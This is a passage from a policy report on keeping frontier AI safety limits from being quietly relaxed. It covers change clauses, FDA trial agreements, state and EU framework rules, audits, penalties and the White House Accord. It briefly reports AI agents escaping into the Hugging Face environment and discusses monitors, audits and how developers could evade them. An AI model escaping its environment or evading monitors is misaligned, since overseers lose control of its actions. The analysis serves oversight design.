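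The people who benefit from relaxing a limit shouldn't be the only ones who approve the change. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This is better than letting a product team decide, but the board is still responsible for the company's commercial success. Elected politicians approved the EU delay in public, which gives it a legitimacy that the corporate changes lack. The diesel factor came from officials whose governments were protecting their own car industries.

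Added protection should reduce the same harm as the limit it replaces. The EU's ban on tools for making fake intimate images is worthwhile, but it doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027. Anthropic's risk reports more closely address the danger that the pause pledge covered. The diesel road test is the best example because it cut emissions from cars that had passed the old test despite polluting heavily.

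On these questions, the EU had the strongest case for delaying, although the length of the delay and the exemption for systems already on sale are harder to defend. Anthropic had the weakest case for its security change. The change to the pause pledge falls between them, because the company explained its decision fully and added real protection but acted on a prediction. The diesel decision was partly an improvement and partly a concession, and only the detailed numbers show which part was which.

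The test works only on changes with an identifiable date. If the baseline moves with competitors' releases, the permitted risk can rise for years without a revision, an approval or a change-log entry.

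## Writing limits that are hard to change

The parties can make a limit harder to relax by agreeing on how anyone may change it. They should do this before they know which models the limit will restrict, because a developer that expects to need an exception soon will push for an easy way to get one.

### Nine clauses and their costs

| Clause | Relaxation it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, dated version of the text | Narrowed wording, moving baseline | Even small corrections need a formal amendment |
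| Tests chosen before results are known | Weakened test | A better test has to wait for the next model |
| A named decision-maker | Exceptions that nobody admits approving | One official becomes a bottleneck and a target for lobbyists |
| Burden of proof on whoever wants the change | Raised threshold without new evidence | Some harmless changes fail for lack of data |
| Notice before the change takes effect | Last-minute relaxation of any kind | Useful corrections arrive late |
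| Published reasons | Unexplained cuts to safeguards | Reasons can reveal weaknesses to attackers |
| No changes while a release is pending | Threshold or safeguards adjusted to fit one model | A real mistake in the rule stays in force |
| Exceptions with an end date | Permanent exceptions, repeated postponement | Customers may lose a model at short notice |
| Automatic tightening or expiry | Moving baseline, clearances based on old tests | The limit may tighten for no good reason |

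When a version of the limits is fixed, the annexes have to be fixed with it. If a threshold compares a model with "existing tools", an annex should list those tools and their versions. That annex needs the same protection as the main text because a limit can be loosened through its technical details, as when European officials relaxed the diesel emissions limit through a technical multiplier.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose developers propose relaxing ten limits, and the evidence clearly supports three of the changes, clearly counts against two and is inconclusive on the other five. Three changes go through if developers have to prove their case, while eight go through if the oversight body has to prove that a change is dangerous.

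A ban on changing rules before a release can leave a developer that releases models often with little time to change them. If a developer releases a model every three months and the ban covers the six weeks before each release, it can change its rules in only about half the year. A 90-day ban would almost never lift. The parties can avoid this problem by letting a developer relax a rule at any time, but only for models it has not yet started training.

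End dates need a cap on renewals, or a developer could make a 30-day exception last almost a year by renewing it eleven times. When an exception or a clearance expires, the developer has to justify itself again. The parties need to be more careful about letting the limit itself expire, because the oversight body would then have to negotiate a new one from scratch.

Tightening a limit automatically can also make testing more expensive. Suppose an agreement allows a filter to miss 1% of dangerous requests and halves that figure every year. To confirm that the filter meets the first limit, testers need to see it catch about 300 dangerous requests in a row. They need about 600 a year later and 1,200 the year after that.

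### How the FDA agrees on drug trials in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used several of these clauses since a 1997 law created special protocol assessment. Before starting a major trial, a drug company can ask the agency to agree in writing on the trial's design, its size and what will count as success. The company wants to know that the agency won't reject the design years later, after the company has paid for the trial.

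Patients benefit too, because the company can't choose its measure of success after seeing the results. If a company tests a useless drug on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the drug has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), its guidance to companies, describes the procedure:

1. The company normally meets the agency to discuss the trial and identify the difficult questions.
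2. It submits one complete protocol, including the statistical analysis, and asks specific questions about it. A clinical trial no longer qualifies once the company has begun screening or enrolling patients.
3. The agency aims to reply within 45 calendar days. If it needs outside advice, it should tell the company within that time and reply within 45 days of getting the advice. If the company sends revisions that the agency didn't ask for, the agency normally treats the request as withdrawn, and the revised protocol starts a new 45-day period.
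4. The reply records what the agency accepts and what it doesn't. If there is no agreement, the company can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting or run the trial anyway.

An agreement covers the trial features that determine whether the results could support approval, such as who can enter, the dose, the endpoints (the outcomes measured) and the planned analysis. It doesn't guarantee that the agency will approve the drug.

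Once testing has begun, the agreement can change in only two ways. The company and the agency can agree on a change in writing, or the director of the division reviewing the drug can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging its safety or effectiveness has emerged since testing began. Examples in the guidance include new data that cast doubt on an endpoint, safety concerns about similar drugs and false statements by the company. If the company changes an endpoint without permission, the agency is no longer bound by the agreement.

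A director considering withdrawing an agreement must send the company written reasons and offer a meeting, and may consult outside experts. If the director goes ahead, the company gets a letter setting out the evidence and another chance to meet, and it can appeal to more senior officials. Anthropic had none of this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's directive took effect immediately and gave no specific details. Officials who fear an imminent attack can't always wait for a meeting, but they could hold one within days of acting.

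The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements up to 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1% of them. The FDA attributes the low rate to careful review. The rate is good evidence that an agency can honour its agreements for two decades while keeping the power to withdraw them. It is weaker evidence that the agreed endpoints were sound, because an agency may be reluctant to admit that it accepted a poor one.

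The grounds for withdrawal are also vague. BIO (2016), a trade association for biotechnology companies, told the agency that a fuller description of "substantial scientific issue" was crucial for companies deciding whether to seek an agreement. The final guidance still describes its list of examples as incomplete. Both sides could argue over a similar phrase in an AI agreement, so the agreement should at least specify what kind of evidence would qualify.

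### The agreement Amarin lost

In October 2013, the FDA withdrew its agreement with the drug company Amarin. Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA had approved it in 2012 for patients with triglyceride levels of at least 500 milligrams per decilitre. Amarin's ANCHOR trial tested it on patients who were already taking statins and had levels between 200 and 500. In 2011, Amarin announced that the drug had met the trial's endpoint, a change in triglyceride levels.

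According to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013), the FDA no longer accepted lower triglycerides as enough evidence that Amarin's drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients. In large trials, other drugs that lower triglycerides had not further reduced heart attacks and strokes in patients on statins. Citeline's *FDA Makes It Formal, Rescinds SPA For Amarin’s ANCHOR Study* reported that triglycerides were no longer an acceptable surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading.

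Amarin asked the FDA to reconsider. According to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall*, the FDA refused, saying that Amarin's evidence supported testing whether the drug prevented heart attacks and similar events. Amarin was already running a trial to test this, called REDUCE-IT. According to Amarin, the FDA used that trial as the basis for approving the drug in December 2019 to reduce cardiovascular risk in some high-risk patients. The approval came more than six years after the FDA withdrew the agreement.

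The agency could still have been right in 2013 even though the drug eventually succeeded, because the triglyceride results alone couldn't have established that the drug prevented heart attacks. But Amarin ran the trial it had agreed to and still lost the benefit of the agreement. Tests of AI models have the same weakness as triglycerides. A score on a hacking exercise stands in for real attacks, and testers may discover that it predicts them badly. An AI agreement therefore also needs a way to drop a test that is no longer informative, even if this is unfair to a developer that prepared for it.

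The drug procedure would need several changes to work for AI. Drug companies value the FDA's agreement because the agency can refuse to approve their products. A testing institute with no power over releases has much less to offer AI developers. The procedure also mainly restrains the agency, since a company that departs from the protocol loses only the agency's promise. With AI, the developer is usually the one that wants to loosen the limit, so departing from an agreed test should count as failing it.

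Timing is another problem because forty-five days is longer than the review period under Executive Order 14409. The parties would therefore have to agree on the tests while the developer is still training the model.

### What AI rules require when a framework changes

Safety frameworks have much weaker protection against change than drug protocols do.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
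|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Reasons | A public justification for any material change | The same | A change log explaining every update |
| Deadline | Publication within 30 days | The same | Full text to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update |
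| Outside approval | None | None | None |
| Notice before the change takes effect | None | None | None |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires the framework to describe how the developer updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

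The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly identical wording on changes, but the state's Department of Financial Services can also make regulations after public consultation, according to Davis Polk (2026). The department might use this power to specify which changes are material, a term the developer otherwise interprets first. From 2028, a new office in the department must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act.

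Illinois has since copied the annual review and the 30-day deadline and is the first state to require independent audits of the leading developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers there don't have to publish frameworks until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Signatories to the EU's code must reassess their frameworks ahead of schedule if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, or if a model's abilities change materially. Each assessment must cover the next 12 months and list any times the company broke its own framework, with the reasons.

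The code published by the European Commission also requires each framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a safeguard its rivals all used would find it hard to claim that its framework still complied. This is the closest any of these rules comes to banning companies from weakening their frameworks, but it offers little protection if all the leading companies relax their safeguards together.

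None of the rules prevents a developer from changing a threshold to fit a model it is about to release. Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold at 50% on some test and its new model scores 55%. The developer could raise the threshold to 60% on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. Under California's law, the public might not see the new framework or the reason for the change until 29 days after the release. The EU's AI Office might not see them until the following Monday.

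Other duties make this manoeuvre riskier but don't rule it out. California requires a company to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessment, by the time it releases a model, so an alert reader might notice the new threshold sooner. The EU code requires a company to finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but doesn't clearly apply that deadline to later updates. The company also decides when an update counts as confirmed, and that confirmation starts the five-day period for telling the AI Office.

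Outsiders can do little when a developer gives a poor reason for changing its framework. California and New York prohibit materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so inventing a reason is legally risky. But a developer can give a reason that is true but weak, such as that the old threshold was slowing its releases. The rules also don't cover relaxations that happen without a change to the framework, such as when a baseline moves with competitors' releases.

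The disclosure duties still have some value. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks in 2025 without publishing a log of their reasons, but California now requires large developers to explain material changes to their frameworks. Journalists and legislators can compare the explanation with the developer's release schedule. However, disclosure does little for anyone harmed by a model before the explanation appears.

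### The case for flexibility

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 repeats the line. The pace of progress supports this view. The UK institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold between annual reviews. A test that separated safe models from dangerous ones in January may be too easy to tell them apart by summer.

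A rigid limit can also keep an obsolete safeguard in place. Suppose an agreement requires staff to read every conversation a filter flags, at a cost of $20 million a year, and a new automated monitor catches more attacks for $5 million. If the parties can't amend the agreement, the developer has to keep paying for the worse method. The EU code avoids some of this rigidity. Its introduction recognises that companies may find more efficient ways to reach equal or better safety, and it encourages readers to interpret the rules by their purpose. Negotiators can also reduce rigidity by specifying the result a safeguard must achieve and letting the developer choose the method.

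Rigidity also affects what the parties agree to. A developer that can't revisit a 50% threshold for two years may insist on 70% to give itself a margin. If the agreement is voluntary, a developer that can't amend it may withdraw. Rules that make it hard to relax a limit may also make it just as hard to tighten one after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

These arguments support changing limits often, but not letting the developer change them alone, without notice, in the week of a launch. A scheduled review can address much of the problem, provided the existing limit stays in force until the parties agree on a new one.

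The bargaining model shows how much this default matters. In its first example, the developer could release without a deal, and the limit settled at 0.3. Now suppose the parties already have a limit of 0.5 that stays in force if the review fails. Complying with it costs the developer 50, so V − dD is 50. The limit is worth 50 to the oversight body, so dR is 50 too. The formula gives

s* = 50/200 + 50/200 = 0.5

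Neither the developer nor the body gains anything by refusing to agree. If the limit instead lapsed whenever a review failed, the developer could block the review and get back to 0.3. The parties would still move away from 0.5 if both gained from the change, for example by replacing an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one that works equally well.

The calculation assumes that the developer can't leave the whole agreement. If it can, it will follow the default only while it has enough reason to stay. The default also makes a bad limit as hard to change as a good one, and the side that benefits from it may stall. The parties can reduce stalling by setting a deadline for a written decision and letting either side call an early review when a test becomes too easy or a serious incident occurs.

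### A specimen clause

The following clause is invented. It covers one ability, attacking a simulated company network, and assumes that the agreement states the permitted risk level elsewhere.

> (1) A model is above the threshold if, without safeguards, it can complete the attack in Annex A in at least half of its attempts. (2) The oversight body runs the attack 50 times on the version the developer intends to release, with safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per run. Breaking the rules of the test counts as completing the attack. (3) The body clears the model if the model completes the attack in no more than 22 runs. Clearance lasts three months, or until the developer trains the model further. A model without clearance must have the safeguards in Annex B. (4) Only the body's director may change this clause or its annexes. Whoever proposes a relaxation must show, with evidence that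 did not exist at signing, that the risk would stay within the permitted level. Whoever proposes a tightening must show that the risk would otherwise exceed that level. The director publishes the change and the reasons 60 days before a relaxation takes effect and 10 days before a tightening does. A relaxation applies only to models whose main training run starts after it takes effect. (5) The director may exempt one named model, once, for up to 30 days, and must publish the reasons the same day. Models the public can download do not qualify. (6) The director reviews this clause every six months and issues a written decision within 30 days. The current text applies until a change takes effect.

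The threshold describes the model's true ability, which the test can only estimate. The pass mark is 22 rather than 25 to reduce false passes. At $1,000 a run, the whole test costs $50,000.

The rule on breaking the test suits a test of hacking, but it would be a poor rule for a test of biological knowledge.

The three-month clearance is part of the margin. It accounts for attackers finding better ways to use an unchanged model. The rule on further training covers changes to the model.

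Under the change rule, nobody can get a limit relaxed by citing evidence that already existed at signing. The different notice periods let the body respond to a new danger fairly quickly while giving outsiders two months to challenge a relaxation. If a limit is tightened because of an unrepaired weakness, publishing the reasons could help attackers, so the director might need to withhold some technical details until the developer has fixed the weakness.

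Having the director alone decide makes it clear whom to blame, but the director works for one of the parties. A developer would therefore reasonably want a right of appeal to someone above the director, as drug companies have at the FDA. The limit should stay in force as currently written during the appeal, so that a developer can't suspend it by appealing.

Suppose a developer's model completes the attack in 25 of the 50 runs, six weeks before its launch. The developer can install the safeguards in Annex B or ask for an exception. It can also propose a higher pass mark, but that would help only a model it hasn't started training. Only an exception would let it release this model without the safeguards, so lobbyists would concentrate on exceptions. An exception lasts 30 days at most and excludes downloadable models, because nobody could recall the copies when it ended.

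## Checking compliance and imposing penalties

The specimen clause requires a new test whenever a developer trains a cleared model further. If nobody outside the company learns of the extra training, the developer can skip the test and keep selling the model. An agreement therefore needs ways to find breaches, and penalties large enough that hiding a breach isn't worth the risk.

### Six ways to find a breach

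| Check | What it can detect | Access it needs | How its independence can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | Missing tests, contradictions between documents | Whatever the law makes the developer hand over | The developer chooses the tests and the wording |
| Incident reports | Failures that have already happened | The developer's logs | The developer decides what counts as an incident |
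| Whistleblowers | Concealment, pressure on staff | A confidential channel and legal protection | Employees may own shares that a scandal would devalue |
| Outside audits | Gaps between policy and practice | Models without safeguards, internal records, interviews | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Decisions and changes as they happen | System accounts, meetings, unfinished models | They start to think like colleagues, and the company can send them home |
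| Government inspection | Breaches that a developer would hide from an invited guest | Legal power to demand records and test models | Political pressure, or dependence on the developer's experts |

Developer reports require the fewest resources from the oversight body, but they contain only what the developer chooses to include. They are still useful because an investigator who later finds a contradictory test result can use the written claim against the company. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the EU AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

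Incident reports have legal deadlines. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours, and the EU's code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. These periods start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful one. An oversight body that ranked companies by their number of reported incidents would probably favor those with poor monitoring.

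Whistleblowers can reveal things that tests can't, such as a manager's order to rerun an evaluation until the model passed. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A product engineer who finds a hidden result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

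Legal protection doesn't remove the financial pressure on employees not to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it, but an engineer with $5 million in shares still has a reason to stay quiet.

### What an audit can establish

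Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than any customer. They also found that evaluators usually assessed a system once, although companies often changed it afterwards. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
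| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, training logs, decision records and staff | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
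| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

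The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-1 auditor could run the 50 simulated attacks in the specimen clause. Confirming that the model on sale is the one that was tested would need an AAL-2 audit, and ruling out secret further training would need at least AAL-3. Until AAL-3 audits exist, an oversight body would have to take the developer's word about further training or hope that a whistleblower comes forward.

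An accurate audit can also mislead if it covers the wrong things. Suppose a company runs twelve versions of its models and one has no filters. An auditor who picks three at random has a 25% chance of including it, but if the company picks the three, the chance may be zero. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. They also warn that a company can change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Strong protections on a public product, they add, do nothing if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded research server.

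Payment is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. A levy on developers, with the oversight body assigning the auditors, would achieve this with little public money.

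### Evaluators and inspectors inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and can see a decision before it takes effect. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups are the closest current example. These groups' access goes beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but OpenAI can end it, so they are no more independent than AAL-1 auditors.

Other industries have used resident inspectors for decades, with mixed results. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None was assigned to the unit that had just lost billions of dollars on derivatives. Examiners inside an AI company could similarly miss a growing danger in an internal research model if they spent all their time on the main product.

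Long stays also create loyalty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant and reassigns them after at most seven years. AI evaluators would need a shorter limit, perhaps a year or two, because they may hope for a job at the company, where the pay is far higher.

Government inspectors don't need a developer's permission if the law gives them access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access through the model's interface or to its source code. The American review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and gives officials no such power. Because that review is secret, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks for public oversight of the government's own process.

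### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks experts can let the manufacturer's staff certify products on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft. When it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

The case for delegation was reasonable. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and the FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The previous decade had also been exceptionally safe for American airlines.

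The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it to move the tail stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed. An international panel of aviation regulators later concluded that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died in the crashes.

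In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that at least four delegated employees knew of the test, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

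Delegation failed here partly because Boeing controlled the careers of the people checking it, and partly because the design changed after the FAA had formed its view. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve individual delegates and forbidding managers to interfere with them. An AI company's internal safety team has less protection, since no regulator appoints its members or can defend them. An oversight body that relied on such a team should at least interview its members without their managers and examine for itself anything that changed after approval.

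### Sanctions available and sanctions used

| Sanction | In force | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Requests for information |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
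| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's law | Audits from 2028 | Compulsory independent audits | Audits not yet due |
| US export controls | Long-standing | Bans, licence requirements and fines | One directive, against two Anthropic models |
| US law on deceptive business practices | Long-standing | Orders, and fines for breaking them | An investigation |

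The EU can fine a developer for breaking its duties under the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Mätzler notes that the AI Office's first requests, in August, were titled "Simple request for information" but were not simple to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the break-ins in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, but its spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

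The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said in response that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That looks safer, because both companies signed a code promising to assess risks during development. If the Commission loses this argument, a developer could cause serious harm with an unreleased model and face no fine under the Act.

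The largest sanction in the United States so far came under export control law, which has nothing to do with AI safety. The Commerce Department used it to take Claude Fable 5 off the market for nineteen days. A breach of export rules can bring a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violators can go to prison. These penalties are for unauthorised exports, so they give a developer no direct reason to improve its tests.

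Companies can also be liable for broken promises, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that deceive customers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating the order.

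The FTC has now opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). This kind of liability depends on a company having said something definite. A promise to delay any model scoring above 50% can be proven false, but a promise to "take safety seriously" almost certainly can't. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, unless the law also requires specific ones.

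### How much a fine deters

Suppose a developer has a run rate of $47 billion, meaning its current sales would bring in that much over a year. If regulators treated this as its annual turnover, its turnover would average about $129 million a day, or $89,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | After allowing for a 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first RAISE violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | About 1 minute |
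| A later RAISE violation | $3 million | 34 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| EU maximum | $1.41 billion | 11 days | About 1 day |

The last column multiplies the fine by the chance of having to pay it. A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds that expected fine.

In a hypothetical case, the developer skips a required test to launch a model two weeks early, and the model adds 20% to its revenue. The early launch brings in about $360 million. The full EU fine would far exceed that gain if the developer were certain to pay it, but at a 10% chance of detection the expected fine is only $141 million. The chance of detection would have to reach about 26% before the fine deterred the developer. Under the American state laws, the developer could admit the violation on the first day and earn back the $1 million penalty in under an hour.

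Better detection is a cheap way to make a large fine a stronger deterrent. If an audit costing $1 million raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the expected EU fine would rise from $141 million to $423 million, enough to change the company's decision. The same audit would raise the expected cost of a $1 million penalty by only $200,000, less than the cost of the audit. Better detection would therefore add little deterrence in California and New York unless their penalties were larger.

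Using several checks helps if they can fail independently. If incident reports, whistleblowers and auditors had a 10%, 10% and 20% chance, respectively, of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one did would be about 35%. That chance would be lower if all three relied on logs that the developer could edit.

The calculation overstates the EU's fine because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company may be far below its run rate. If the developer earned $10 billion in the previous year, the maximum would be $300 million, just over two days of current revenue. The Commission must also keep its fines proportionate, so they may be well below the maximum. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

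The calculation understates the effect on companies with thin profits. If the developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a fine of 3% of revenue takes 30% of a year's profit. Executives also care about their reputations and about losing customers. State penalties apply per violation, so prosecutors could increase the total by counting each misleading statement separately. They would need 1,410 violations to match the EU's maximum.

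Losing access to a market can cost more than any of these fines. If the EU provides a fifth of the developer's revenue, 55 days off the EU market would cost as much as the maximum fine. Similarly, the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, while the criminal penalty it agreed to over the aircraft in 2021 was $243.6 million, or about 21 hours of its 2018 revenue. But a ban also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, so officials hesitate to impose one, and developers know that. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid needs credible steps between a letter and a ban, and a fine that a company can earn back in 11 minutes is too small to serve as one.

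### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen a different approach for now. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

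The text first makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out four layers of control. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What a company should do | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
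| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether they work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

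The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to put the four layers into law, and say they are committed to them whether or not a law requires it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording.

The companies will define the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord contains no capability threshold, permitted risk level or pass criterion, and that it does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. An auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" is therefore checking them against the company's own intentions. The auditor can truthfully approve a monitor that catches half of all escape attempts if that is the rate the company intended.

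Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks had similar freedom, designing the scenarios for their own stress tests. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve sets the scenarios, while banks can still use their own models to estimate the losses. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) recommends a comparable split for AI, in which regulators define the risk levels and accredited auditors verify the results.

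The order of the milestones is odd. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee should review compliance by the day those standards are due, so it may have almost nothing to review. Checking whether controls work in practice is roughly an AAL-2 task, which takes months, so the first board meetings can have at best a brief AAL-1 audit to consider. A company could truthfully announce in February that it had met every milestone without customers learning much more about its models.

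The text also doesn't specify what happens if a company breaks its commitments, although House Speaker Mike Johnson had earlier mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short, as Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Companies don't have to publish the audits or send them to the government, so the public and the government might never learn of a breach.

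Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements that a US committee negotiates with companies before risky foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article, whose writer worked on such agreements, objects that the accord states only what the companies "believe" each "should" do, and that nobody could prove such a statement false.

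The closing declaration is more definite than the four layers. If a company told customers that it was committed to an outside audit and never hired an auditor, the FTC would have some basis for action. The December dates also make the accord slightly easier to verify, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor and who it is, but they don't make it enforceable.

### Voluntary accords or binding law

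The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies signed it in a day and agreed to have auditors within about three months. Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years after the first draft of the EU's AI Act. Voluntary audits could also show which methods work before legislators make one of them compulsory. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. Baker Botts reports a separate worry from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

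Companies may also be more candid with auditors under a voluntary accord. A company that faces a fine for every fault it admits will consult its lawyers before telling an auditor anything, but without fines it can treat the auditor as a source of free advice. Candour only helps if the company fixes the faults an auditor finds, and the accord leaves that decision to the company.

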